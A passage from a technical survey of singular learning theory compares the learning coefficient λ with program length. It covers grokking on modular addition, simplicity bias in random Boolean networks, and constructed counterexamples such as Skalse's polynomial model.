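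For networks that had generalised, the estimates of λ rose almost exactly in proportion to p, at about twice the theoretical value for a network with a single frequency. The same architecture was also trained on a random operation in which swapping a and b left the answer unchanged but the answers otherwise followed no rule, so it could only memorise them. For these networks, λ grew roughly with p² and, up to p = 25, nearly equalled the number of memorised answers, apart from a constant offset.

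This agrees with the idea that λ tracks complexity, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The memorising networks reached a loss near zero only for small p, so the most reliable results for the two tasks overlap only between p = 23 and p = 25. The memorising networks were also trained on random answers rather than modular addition. Random answers have no short program, so the experiment doesn't show that a network that memorises modular addition has a higher λ than one that learns the rule from the same examples.

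The number of frequencies made little difference to the λ estimates. For the largest prime, training runs ended with between four and seven circles, but their estimates were within about 10% of each other. The proposed explanation is that the circles are redundant. If either of two circles is enough for a low loss, the loss behaves like w₁²w₂², which has the same λ as w₁² alone. This can only be part of the explanation, because the loss with several circles is usually much lower than the product formula predicts, and in the pizza network above, a single circle gave the right answer less than a third of the time. The hackathon team expected the pattern to hold only for a moderate amount of regularisation.

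The team also estimated λ at checkpoints during training and thought that the estimate followed the test loss closely, although it used only training data. One commenter could not tell from the λ curve when generalisation began. The test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, but around that time the λ estimate only began to climb faster, which the commenter thought the falling training loss might explain.

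It is also unclear how much grokking there was to detect. The example code puts 95% of the pairs in the training set, and at that share other researchers see little delay between fitting the training data and generalising. High test accuracy is also weaker evidence against memorisation with such a large training set, because about 93% of the held-out pairs appear in it in the other order. A lookup table that ignored order would answer those correctly.

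### Predicting when a network will grok

Lakkapragada's study of December 2025 asked whether free energy could predict how long grokking takes. It borrowed the Arrhenius law from chemistry, in which the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on energy. The hypothesis was that the time r between memorising and generalising follows

r ∝ exp(β · ΔF),

where ΔF is the difference in free energy between the two states and β depends on settings such as the learning rate.

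Lakkapragada trained 500 networks with p = 53 on 40% of the pairs. Only 168 grokked, and for these a plot of log r against ΔF had a negative slope with wide scatter. Lakkapragada considered this consistent with the hypothesis. However, he defines ΔF as the earlier free energy minus the later one and states that it is negative, which would mean that free energy rises when a network groks. And if β is positive, the formula as written predicts a positive slope.

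The sample also probably lacks the longest times, because some of the other 332 runs might have grokked with more training. Lakkapragada repeated the test with 60 runs on a different kind of small network, but the line sloped upwards or downwards depending on how he detected the transitions, and he calls this result inconclusive.

The analogy with chemistry leaves out the most important quantity, the height of the energy barrier between two states. The speed of a reaction depends on this height, and two reactions that release the same energy can have very different barriers. ΔF compares only the starting and final states. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating the barrier as future work, and without one the hypothesis has not been tested fairly.

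### λ during grokking

Two other studies followed λ through training with p = 53. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compared it with an estimate of how many separate features a network's units represent. The estimate fell sharply at epoch 60, when the network generalised, whereas λ rose early in training and then declined smoothly. λ therefore did not mark the transition, despite having a correlation of 0.91 with the feature estimate over the whole run.

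Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) report the clearest pattern in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units, which square their inputs, on 40% of the pairs. Averaged over 100 random seeds, λ rose to a peak after the network had memorised the training pairs, then fell as test accuracy climbed. It kept falling for a while after both training and test accuracy had levelled off. Higher learning rates went with lower peaks and shorter delays.

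Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a move from a memorising region with a high λ to a generalising region with a low one. Their own formulas do not support that order. For a generalising network with K units, the formula is

λ = K(3p − 1)/2,

because each unit has 3p weights and rescaling leaves one direction free. This gives 80,896 for their network. For memorising, they treat the hidden layer as frozen and get a value between about 2,800 and 27,100. The generalising value would be below this whole range only if no more than 35 units were effectively in use. That is possible, but Cullen and colleagues also found that the final λ grew in proportion to the number of units, which suggests that the networks used most of them.

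The two formulas are not really comparable, because the second ignores every change to the hidden layer. The first formula also gives too high a count for this network, at 161,792 directions. With 2,809 possible inputs and 53 outputs, 148,877 numbers determine all the network's predictions, so the loss near an exact solution can curve in at most that many directions. The measured fall in λ is therefore better evidence than the theory offered for it.

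### Training loss and loss on all inputs

The definition of λ uses the average loss over the whole distribution of inputs, but Cullen and colleagues, like the 2023 project, estimated λ from the training pairs alone. This may not matter much for a network that has learned the rule, but a memorising network fits only the training pairs, so the estimate measures a different quantity from the one defined.

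A memorising network is far from a minimum of the loss over all inputs. With p = 113 and 30% of the pairs in training, even a memorising network that gave equal probability to every answer on unseen pairs would have an average loss of about 3.3, which would add about 12,700 to its free energy over 3,830 fresh examples. This loss would be enough to explain why a Bayesian learner prefers the rule, whatever the values of λ for the two solutions.

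Both solutions can have almost no loss on the training pairs, so λ could decide between them. This is the relevant comparison for grokking, because the network sees the same examples repeatedly. But the free energy formula describes what happens as the amount of data grows, and here that amount is fixed. Cullen and colleagues therefore treat which solution the posterior favours and when training moves from one to the other as separate questions.

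A memorising network may not be at a minimum of the loss, even on the training pairs. Once every answer is right, scaling up the scores keeps lowering the usual classification loss, so it has no minimum at finite weights. Weight decay can stop this growth, but only by balancing the gradient of the loss, which is then not zero. If a network can get from memorising to generalising by steady descent, the memorising solution was never in a separate basin. An estimator that samples weights around such a point may find lower losses and return a value that is too low, or even negative.

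The 2023 project dealt with this by forbidding steps along the gradient, to keep the walk from sliding into a better region. The results were consistent from run to run, but they are not strictly learning coefficients, and the team described them as an ad hoc extension. Cullen and colleagues used a squared-error loss, which does have a minimum at finite weights, but their values from the middle of training are estimates at points the network was about to leave.

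### How much depends on the sampler

The walk's settings affect the estimate as well. Let β be its inverse temperature, n the number of examples and γ the strength of the pull towards the starting point. A direction in which the loss has curvature h should add 1/2 to λ. A long walk in fact adds

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

Cullen and colleagues used β = 30/n and γ = 5. At these settings, a direction with a curvature of 1/6 adds only 1/4 to the estimate, and much flatter directions add almost nothing. The walk also takes about 1,000 steps to settle in such a direction, but they ran each walk for 700. The theoretically recommended value, β = 1/log n, is about five times higher than theirs for their roughly 1,124 training pairs.

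Other studies used different sampler settings. The 2023 example code takes 3,000 steps that are ten times larger, and Lakkapragada took 500 steps that were thirty times larger. Bereska and colleagues chose their settings by grid search. The absolute values are therefore hard to compare between studies. Cullen and colleagues kept the sampler the same in all their runs and relied only on comparisons between them, which is safer. These comparisons can still mislead because the formula above depends on curvature. If training makes some directions flatter but not exactly flat, the estimate will fall even though the true λ is unchanged.

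### The rule or the weights that carry it out

Taken at face value, the estimates for networks that have generalised do not follow the length of the rule.

| Change | Shortest program for the rule | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| p doubles | about one bit longer | about doubles |
| Seven frequencies instead of four | unchanged | within about 10% |
| Wider network, 2023 project | unchanged | rises, but less than in proportion |
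| Wider network, Cullen and colleagues | unchanged | rises in proportion to width |

λ grows with p because the network has to store each number's position on the circle in its embedding, with separate weights for each of the p numbers. A program can calculate every position from one formula, so a larger p adds almost nothing to the program's length. The network's weights also follow a regular pattern, but the architecture doesn't enforce it. Moving one weight away from the pattern makes some of the answers worse, so each weight can add to λ. The identity matrix had a high λ for the same reason.

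Memorising takes more weights still, since the number of answers to store grows with p². For large enough p, a network that has learned the rule should have the lower λ, as the 2023 estimates suggest. The two solutions differ in λ because they need different numbers of weights, and the fact that the weights of one follow a formula doesn't affect λ.

The memorising solution can even have the lower λ when the two solutions come from different architectures. In a side experiment on fitting sine waves, Lakkapragada compared a wide ReLU network that memorised the data with a simple model, built from sines and cosines, that generalised. The memorising network had the lower λ, which Lakkapragada attributed to its much greater degeneracy.

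## Boolean functions and the probability of simple outputs

If the padding argument applied to neural networks, simple functions would take up a large share of weight space. For small Boolean functions, which map a few input bits to one output bit, researchers can check this without estimating λ by sampling a network's weights at random many times and counting how often each function appears.

### Common outputs have short descriptions

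The theory behind these experiments also applies outside neural networks. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, consider any computable map f from a finite set of inputs to a set of outputs. Let P(x) be the share of inputs that produce the output x, and let n be the number of inputs.

A program that has f and n available can run f on every input and list each output with its probability. A standard code then gives each output x a codeword of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits, so that common outputs get short codewords. The program and the codeword together are enough to print x, and therefore

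K(x | f, n) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + O(1),

where the left side is the length of the shortest program for x when f and n are given. For example, an output that comes from one input in 1,000 has a description of about 11 bits, plus a constant. Rearranging gives

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | f, n) + O(1)).

The proof is easier than that of the coding theorem because f always finishes, so the program can calculate the probabilities exactly.

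The bound is most useful when the map is simple, meaning that f and n take far fewer bits to describe than a typical output. One can then replace K(x | f, n) with K(x). Dingle and colleagues also give an example of a map that is not simple, which multiplies a string of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 matrix of random 1s and −1s and records which results are negative. Some outputs are far more common than others, but the common outputs are not simpler than the rest. This matrix takes 1,024 bits to describe and an output takes at most 32, so the details of the matrix determine which outputs are common. When Dingle and colleagues built matrices by shifting a single row, the common outputs were simple only if that row was simple.

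In place of K, experiments use an estimate K̃ from data compression. The usual choice, based on the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, counts the distinct patterns in a string. The working form of the bound is

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on x. This version is a conjecture rather than a theorem. It needs further conditions, including that the map is nonlinear, has many more inputs than outputs, and rarely produces strings like the digits of pi, which look random to a compressor. Dingle and colleagues found that it worked well for maps as different as RNA folding and a model of financial trading.

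### Random networks with seven input bits

For a neural network, the map takes a setting of the weights to the function's truth table, which lists the function's output for every input. The map is simple because a short program can load the weights and run the network on each input.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output bit. It has about 2,000 weights and biases. Seven bits give 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so each function's truth table is a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network can compute almost all of them.

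They drew up to 10¹⁰ random settings of the weights. If every function were equally likely, even a sample of this size would almost certainly contain no function twice. In fact some functions came up very often. The probability of the function in place r of the ranking was close to

P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r).

By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1% and the millionth about one in 89 million. If the formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because a sample of 10¹⁰ can't measure probabilities below about 10⁻¹⁰. Changing the distribution of the weights had little effect on the curve.

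All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Probability also fell as the size of a function's smallest logical formula grew, and as changing one or two input bits changed the output more often. Valle Pérez and colleagues left out functions that appeared only once in the sample, since their true probability may be much lower than their observed frequency.

Sterkenburg points out that any predictor corresponds to some description-length function, so in a weak sense every predictor favours simplicity. The experiment is informative because it measured complexity separately from probability, with a compressor that uses no information about the network.

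### Proving the bias for a single unit

The bound implies that any outputs a map favours are simple, but not that the map favours any. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that a bias exists in the simplest case. Joar Skalse later became a critic of singular learning theory.

Their network is a perceptron, a single unit that answers yes if the weighted sum of its input bits is positive. Let t be the number of inputs, out of 2ⁿ, that get a yes. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its size and whatever the other signs, every t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has the same probability, 2^(−n). The reason is that for weights of fixed sizes, each of the 2ⁿ patterns of signs gives a different t. With two weights of sizes 2 and 1, for example, the four patterns give:

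- both positive: t = 3
- only the larger positive: t = 2
- only the smaller positive: t = 1
- both negative: t = 0

With seven bits, the function that always outputs 0 is the only one with t = 0, so it has a probability of 1/128. Seven functions share the 1/128 for t = 1, and far more share it for values of t near 64, so lopsided functions are more probable on average. Lopsidedness is only a crude kind of simplicity, but among functions with the same t, those with low Lempel–Ziv complexity were often sampled more frequently too. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues also prove that adding infinitely wide ReLU layers strengthens the bias towards lopsided functions.

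### Larger initial weights

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) varied this bias to test whether it helps networks generalise. It used networks with ten layers of tanh units, again on seven-bit inputs, and drew their weights from a normal distribution whose width ranged from 1 to 8. When the distribution is wide, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the preference for simple functions weakens. ReLU networks hardly changed. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so in a network without bias terms, scaling every weight by the same positive number leaves each yes-or-no output unchanged.

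Even at width 8, Mingard, Rees and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This bias is still too weak to offset the much larger number of complex functions. The number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In *Beyond Typical Strings*, Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) found approximately this growth for Lempel–Ziv complexity in strings of 64 to 640 bits, using a sampling method that reaches the very rare simple strings.

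If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the drop in probability as K increases cancels the growth in the number of functions, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. This is roughly what happened at width 1. If the probability is instead proportional to 2^(−0.8K), a random network is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely to compute a function of complexity 150 as one of complexity 50. At width 8, random networks were likewise far more likely to compute complex functions than simple ones.

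The difference persisted after training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the rest. Such a training set is fitted by 2⁶⁴ functions, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the unseen inputs. On simple targets, networks initialised with width 8 made many more errors than those initialised with width 1, and they typically settled on functions more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets. Larger initial weights also led to worse generalisation on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. These results are good evidence that the bias matters, although changing the initial weights also changes the course of training.

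### How closely training follows volume

Some researchers propose that a trained network is nearly a random sample from the weights that fit its data, and that trained networks generalise because most of those weights do. Earlier tests of this idea, called the volume hypothesis, gave conflicting results. In experiments with up to 32 training examples, networks found by random guessing generalised worse than trained ones, but estimates with much larger datasets supported the hypothesis.

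Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, looked at the range in between. They used image classifiers with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. They estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk that adjusts itself to visit every combination equally often. They compared the most common test accuracy among settings that fit the training set perfectly with the test accuracy reached by gradient training. Gradient training's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. Volume may therefore explain more of a network's generalisation when data are plentiful than when they are scarce.

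### Simple functions that are rare

The bound only limits a function's probability from above. A complex function can't be common, because its high probability would give it a short description, but a simple function could still be rare. This can't happen on a universal machine, where a short program can be padded with arbitrary bits and many programs therefore compute the same simple function. But a network does not run its weights as a program, so a function with a short program may need an unlikely arrangement of weights.

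The perceptron gives an example that one can calculate exactly. Let each of its seven weights be uniform between −1 and 1, and consider the function that returns the last input bit. The first six weights must all be negative, or the perceptron would say yes to an input whose only 1 is at one of those positions. The last weight must be positive and larger than the other six put together. The signs are right with probability 1/128, and given the right signs, the last weight is large enough with probability 1/7! = 1/5,040. The function therefore has a probability of

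1/128 · 1/5,040 = 1/645,120,

so it is 5,040 times rarer than the function that always says no. With 20 input bits the ratio is 20!, or about 2 × 10¹⁸, although the program for returning the last bit hardly gets longer. In their samples with bell-curve weights, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues found that this function and its six counterparts for the other bits were the most common of those with t = 64, but still much rarer than the most common functions overall.

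The exclusive or of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, looks even simpler. A perceptron can't compute it, so its probability is zero. A network with a hidden layer can compute parity, the version for more bits. As *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) explains, parity depends only on how many of the bits are 1, and a weighted sum of ReLUs can reproduce any function of that count. For seven bits, seven ReLUs are enough.

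Parity is probably still very rare in random networks. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) notes that parity has the highest possible sensitivity, since changing any one bit changes the answer. In the seven-bit experiments, sensitive functions tended to have low probability. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work from the same year showing that a strong preference for simplicity can also prevent transformers from learning from noisy datasets constructed to exploit it.

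Simple but rare outputs appear in nearly every map that researchers have studied. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) give an example in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*. They converted economic time series to binary strings by writing 1 for each value above the series average and 0 for each value below. A run of 0s followed by a run of 1s was about 1,000 times as common as a string of 1s with a single 0 in the middle, although the two had the same estimated complexity. Any steadily growing quantity produces the first pattern, while the second needs one very low value among many high ones.

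They also tested how well complexity predicts which of two outputs is more probable. For a finite-state transducer, a simple computing device, the prediction was right 79% of the time when the two outputs came from random inputs, but only 63% of the time when the outputs were picked uniformly from all outputs. Random inputs mostly produce outputs near the bound because, as *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* explains, outputs far below it come only from simple inputs, and few inputs are simple. Outputs at least ten bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most about 2⁻⁹, or 0.2%, up to a constant factor.

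A large total volume implies a short program for simple maps, but a short program does not imply a large total volume. This is the reverse of the result for noisy Turing machines, where Clift and colleagues proved that short programs have a low λ but not the converse.

### Total volume and λ

In these experiments, a function's probability is its total volume, which is the share of all weight settings that compute it, weighted by the distribution of the weights. λ, by contrast, is the rate at which the volume near one solution shrinks as the tolerance tightens. In the seven-bit network, a small enough change to almost any setting of the weights leaves all 128 answers the same. If the loss counted wrong answers, V(ε) would therefore stop shrinking once ε was small, and λ would be zero for practically every function the network computes, even though the total volumes of these functions may differ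 by a factor of up to 10³⁹.

With a smooth loss, λ need not be zero, but some changes that affect total volume still leave λ the same. For example, widening the normal distribution of the initial weights makes simple functions many orders of magnitude less probable, but it doesn't change λ at any given solution because it only multiplies the volume near that solution by a constant. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect functions with a large total volume to have flat minima too, but note that sharp regions elsewhere in weight space might produce the same function.

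A network with one weight shows that the two measures can rank functions in opposite orders. Let w be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the output, whatever the input, be

s(w) = 101w² / (1 + 100w²).

The network answers yes if s is above 1/2 and no otherwise, so it can compute only two functions, "always no" and "always yes". The value of s is 0 at w = 0 and 1 at w = 1 and w = −1. The loss is the squared difference between s and the correct output.

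Near w = 0, s is about 101w², so the loss for "always no" grows with the fourth power of w and λ = 1/4. Near w = 1, s falls below 1 in proportion to w's distance from 1, so the loss for "always yes" is quadratic and λ = 1/2. By this measure "always no" is more degenerate. But s rises so steeply as w moves away from 0 that the network outputs "no" only when w is between about −0.1 and 0.1. The table gives the share of weights whose loss is within each tolerance.

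| Tolerance ε | Always no (λ = 1/4) | Always yes (λ = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.0% | 29.6% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.010% | 0.005% |

The first row is the total volume, since a loss below 1/4 means the answer is right. "Always yes" has the larger volume at every tolerance down to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, and below that the function with the lower λ has the larger volume. The two functions have equally short programs, so the difference in their volumes comes entirely from the shape of s.

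## Constructed cases where degeneracy and program length disagree

For most trained networks, nobody can calculate either λ or the length of the shortest program. Researchers can build small models in which both can be estimated closely enough to compare. In these models, a highly degenerate solution may have no short program, and a solution with a short program may not be very degenerate. How strongly such a model counts against a link in real networks depends on what its builder had to include to produce the disagreement.

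### A long number built into the coordinates

Take a model that multiplies its input by one weight w, and let the correct weight be a number a\* with a million random digits. The loss is proportional to (w − a\*)², so λ = 1/2. Now write the weight as

w = a\* + u³

and train u instead. Each value of w corresponds to exactly one value of u, so the model can compute the same functions as before. But the correct solution is now u = 0, where the loss is proportional to u⁶, so λ is 1/6. With u¹⁰¹ in place of u³, λ would be 1/202. A program for the function still needs about 3.3 million bits to record the digits of a\*, so a very degenerate solution can go with a very long program.

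The natural reply is that the length has moved into the architecture, since anyone describing the model now has to write out a\*. The earlier bound on K(f) for networks with few weights in use included a term A for the length of the architecture's description, and here A alone is 3.3 million bits. The change of coordinates also amounts to a change of prior. If u is uniform between −1 and 1, the prior density of w is

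1 / (6 · |w − a\*|^(2/3)),

which becomes infinite at a\*. The learner therefore starts with a strong preference for the right answer.

The same construction works for Kolmogorov complexity. A universal machine could print a\* when its program is the single bit 0, and otherwise skip a leading 1 and run the rest as usual. On this machine a\* has a complexity of one bit. The invariance theorem still holds, because an ordinary machine needs a 3.3-million-bit simulator to imitate this one. The example is a reason to choose a simple machine before looking at the string, and nobody treats it as an objection to K.

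Jesse Hoogland, who works on singular learning theory, drew this parallel in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He argued that a family of networks is like a universal machine, so only the relative values of λ within it are interesting. He added a "wild conjecture" that the values of λ for the same distribution in two families should agree up to a constant, after suitable rescaling. Skalse replied that this might be trivially true, since λ has a maximum and a minimum in every family. The theorem for K is useful because strings can be arbitrarily long while the constant stays fixed. A similar theorem for λ would need a sequence of growing networks, and nobody in the discussion proposed one.

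For a model with a single weight, the reply about the architecture always works. Suppose w = g(u) for a fixed, non-constant analytic function g. Then λ is below 1/2 only where the slope of g is zero. Such points are isolated, so a program can find any one of them by solving g′(u) = 0, given a description of g and a few bits to specify which solution to find. If g has a short description, then so do the weights that have solutions with a lower λ. With g(u) = u³ − 3u, for example, the slope is zero at u = 1 and u = −1, so only the weights −2 and 2 have such solutions, with λ = 1/4.

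### A rank-one matrix with arbitrary entries

With more weights, the degenerate solutions need not be isolated. One example is the linear network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, when the correct map is a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix is the product of a column and a row, and 19 numbers specify it. The reduced-rank formula gives a global λ of 40 whatever the matrix's entries are.

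The identity map has rank ten and λ = 50. The table compares it with a rank-one matrix built from random numbers.

| Correct map | λ | Program at 8 bits per number | At 32 bits | At 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, rank one | 40 | about 152 bits | about 608 bits | about 19,000 bits |
| Identity | 50 | a few words of code | the same | the same |

The program lengths in the first row leave out the fixed code that multiplies the column by the row. As the precision increases, the program for the random matrix grows without limit, while λ stays at 40. The more degenerate of the two solutions needs the longer program. The architecture does not explain this, because its description, "multiply by two 10 × 10 matrices", is short and contains none of the entries.

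The example refutes an inequality that a commenter on Skalse's essay proposed, K(f) ≤ κλ, where the constant κ does not depend on f. The commenter correctly argued that one can describe a function by describing the parameter-function map and then the region of weights that compute the function. But finding that region takes roughly λ log₂(1/ε) bits plus a constant, not the λ bits the commenter assumed.

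A better reply is to ask only for a program that comes within ε of the minimum loss. Each of the 19 numbers then needs about ½ log₂(1/ε) bits, so the total is about 9.5 · log₂(1/ε), plus a constant. At ε = 2⁻²⁰ that is 190 bits, while λ log₂(1/ε) is 800. A low λ therefore limits the length of the program in this approximate sense. But λ still doesn't rank the two maps correctly, because the identity has the shorter program at every precision in the table.

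### Weights that spell out π

The opposite case, a non-degenerate solution with a short program, is easier to construct. One example is a linear regression with 15,000 independent inputs, one weight for each, whose correct weights are the first 15,000 digits of π. The loss rises quadratically in every weight, so λ = 7,500, the value for a regular model of this size. The 133-character C program mentioned earlier prints all the weights and is only 1,064 bits long.

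If the correct weights were random digits, the shortest program would probably need almost 50,000 bits, but λ would still be 7,500. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior would not favor the digits of π over random digits, however much data it had. A penalty on the size of the weights would not favor them either, since the digits of π are about as large on average as random ones.

In *Is restricting human agency fine if humans have little control over where*, a collection of his forum comments, Murfet takes λ to be only a lower bound on program length in neural networks, and therefore not a useful approximation to it. This agrees with the rank-one matrix, where λ is low and the program is long. It disagrees with the regression on π if "lower bound" means that λ is at most some constant times K for every architecture. Going from a thousand weights to a million raises λ from 500 to 500,000,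 but the program needs only about ten more bits to specify how many digits to print. The theorem Murfet cites for the bound, from his paper with Clift and Wallbridge, is about noisy Turing machines, which can run a short program that generates the digits.

That difference is also the best reply to the example. Linear regression cannot encode a program in its weights, so it has to store each digit separately. If the architecture instead computed the digits of π itself and multiplied them all by one trainable weight, λ would fall to 1/2, and the description of the architecture would grow by only about a thousand bits. But this architecture requires someone to choose π in advance. Getting the same benefit for every short program would require something like Bushnaq's second conjecture, which remains unproved.

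The reply therefore accounts for linear regression but establishes nothing about transformers. Networks trained on modular addition are far more expressive than a linear regression, yet their estimated λ still grew with p. The zero map's high λ in a linear network is a similar but milder case.

### The same program with fewer test inputs

The value of λ can also change while the weights and the program stay the same. If the 15,000 weights still spell out π but the data contain only 100 different input vectors, none a weighted sum of the others, the loss depends on only 100 combinations of the weights. Moving the weights in the other 14,900 directions doesn't change the loss, so λ falls from 7,500 to 50.

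The same happens for the hand-written Turing machine for detectA, which accepts strings that contain an A. With six test inputs, its λ was between 3 and 4. Suppose the only test input is the string A. If the next state in the row for A and "reject" is correct, the machine enters the accept state in its first step. If the next states in the three rows for "accept" are also correct, it stays there for the second step. These four entries guarantee the right answer whatever the other 26 coordinates are, so λ is at most 4/2 = 2.

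If a solution answers every possible input correctly and the input set is finite, adding inputs to the test can raise λ but never lower it, because each new input can only add to the loss at nearby settings. An input's probability doesn't affect λ as long as it is above zero. When ε is small enough, an input with a probability of one in a billion constrains the weights as much as a common one, so λ can drop abruptly when that probability reaches zero.

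One can reply that λ is being compared with the wrong program. If the string A is the only input, a machine that always accepts does just as well and has a shorter program. So λ should be compared with the complexity of the function on the tested inputs, which, like λ, tends to fall when there are fewer inputs. The reply is reasonable, but it gives up the stronger inference people often want, from a low λ to a short program for the whole function. Two regressions can agree on all 100 test vectors and have λ = 50 there, even if the weights of one are the digits of π and no short program could produce the weights of the other, so a low λ on the test inputs does not show which of them a network has learned.

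Researchers can also use this dependence. Murfet describes work with George Wang, Hoogland and others in which they estimated λ for a small transformer with 3 million parameters, separately on different kinds of text. The estimates showed that some of the model's attention heads were partly specialised for computer code, which a measure that depended only on the program could not have revealed.

### Skalse's polynomial

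The best-known example is in Skalse's essay of November 2023. A learner with 15 weights fits polynomials of degree at most four. The constant term is the product of five weights, the coefficient of x is the product of four, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is a single weight. Both the constant function 1 and the function x⁴ fit the only data point, x = 1 and y = 1.

The constant function is simpler, but Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lower λ. At x⁴, the product of five weights is zero, as are the products of four, three and two, so the weights can move in many directions without changing the function. At the constant function, the product of five has to stay at 1, so there are fewer such directions. Learning should therefore favor the more complicated function, and Skalse expected the same result in a version with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points.

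With the single data point, however, λ = 1/2 for every function that fits, including the constant function and x⁴. The loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients. Changing the single weight on x⁴ always changes this sum at the same rate, so at every solution the loss is quadratic in one direction and constant in the other 14.

The two functions also have the same λ if the data cover enough values of x to determine every coefficient. Each coefficient then adds 1/2 to λ whether its correct value is 0 or 1, so λ is 5/2 for both. Only the multiplicity m differs. A product of k weights has multiplicity k if its correct value is 0, and multiplicity 1 if its correct value is 1. By the rule for separate modules, m is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. The larger m favours x⁴, but only by a factor that is a power of a logarithm, and with so much data at most one of the two functions would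 fit.

A model with two weights does what Skalse intended:

f(x) = v³ + (1 + u³) · x⁴.

This is x⁴ when u = v = 0, and the constant 1 when u = −1 and v = 1. At the data point, the loss is proportional to (u³ + v³)². Near u = v = 0, the loss stays below ε if both weights are within about ε^(1/6) of zero, a region whose area is proportional to ε^(1/3). The rest of the low-loss region there shrinks at the same rate, so λ = 1/3. At the constant function, the loss is quadratic in one direction and flat in the other, so λ = 1/2. x⁴ is therefore more degenerate than the constant here. The architecture's description is short, so the earlier objection about hidden digits does not apply.

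The slip in the example therefore does not affect Skalse's general argument. The theorems of singular learning theory hold for almost any prior and parameter-function map, so they cannot by themselves imply that the preferred functions are simple. Murfet replied in the comments that he was not sure which solution of the polynomial model had the lower λ, but he readily agreed that some model would put the two in the "wrong" order.

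Murfet then separated two questions about generalisation. One is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all. He thought that the theory came close to answering this, provided that its results for unlimited data are a good guide to realistic amounts and that training resembles Bayesian learning. The other question is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about. Here he wrote that the theory had no deep reason to offer, though it did reduce the problem. According to a formula of Watanabe's, the expected loss on new data is

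L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss at the solution, n is the number of examples, and ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the fit to individual examples varies across the posterior. If λ + ν is 100, the second term is 0.01 at 10,000 examples. One then has to explain why networks trained on natural data end up with low values of L₀, λ and ν.

Skalse answered that this was almost exactly the criticism he had meant to make. He agreed that the reduction was relevant but thought that studying the parameter-function map directly would get further. By the end, neither could identify a technical disagreement between them. Murfet also conceded that some popular accounts of the theory had led readers to think it had settled the second question.

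Other defenders of the theory called the polynomial pathological. Liam Carroll, who had written one of those accounts, expected λ and Kolmogorov complexity to be reasonably correlated in practice. Hoogland argued that the polynomial model has the same symmetries at every setting of its weights, whereas a neural network has extra freedom at particular settings. For example, the graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the corner between them disappears, and the threshold of the unit that produced it can move without changing the function. That unit adds 1/2 to λ instead of 1. A function with fewer corners is simpler and leaves more units free in this way.

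In *All of Joar Skalse's Comments + Replies*, Skalse admits that the polynomial is "artificial and cherry-picked" and thinks that Hoogland is probably right about neural networks. But he maintains that there is always another parameterisation in which simpler functions do not have more of this local freedom, and the two-weight model supports this claim.

Commenters also disputed whether Kolmogorov complexity was the right standard. Murfet said that it is not the kind of complexity the theory deals with. Another commenter called it misleading and preferred a suggestion from Skalse's essay, that fully connected networks favour functions with small Boolean circuits. Skalse agreed that he had used the term loosely, and claimed only that a network's bias is mostly correlated with Kolmogorov complexity on typical problems.

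The polynomial is a poor test of K because programs for 1 and x⁴ differ by only a few characters, and changing the programming language can make a larger difference. Skalse said he meant something vaguer, namely that one of the functions looks like a less plausible guess than the other. The rank-one matrix and the digits of π are better tests because the gap in program length can be arbitrarily large.

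### Parity on a hidden subset of bits

The parity problem from earlier, in which the learner has to discover which input bits matter, is a different kind of example. If 10 of 100 input bits matter, the program needs about 44 bits to specify them and the rest of it is short, but gradient training may need about 10²⁰ steps.

It is tempting to count this as a short program without a degenerate solution. But one can write down a network for it and compare its λ with that of an easier task. Let s be the number of relevant bits that are 1. Use ten ReLU units, where unit j computes

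ReLU(s − j + ½), for j = 1 to 10.

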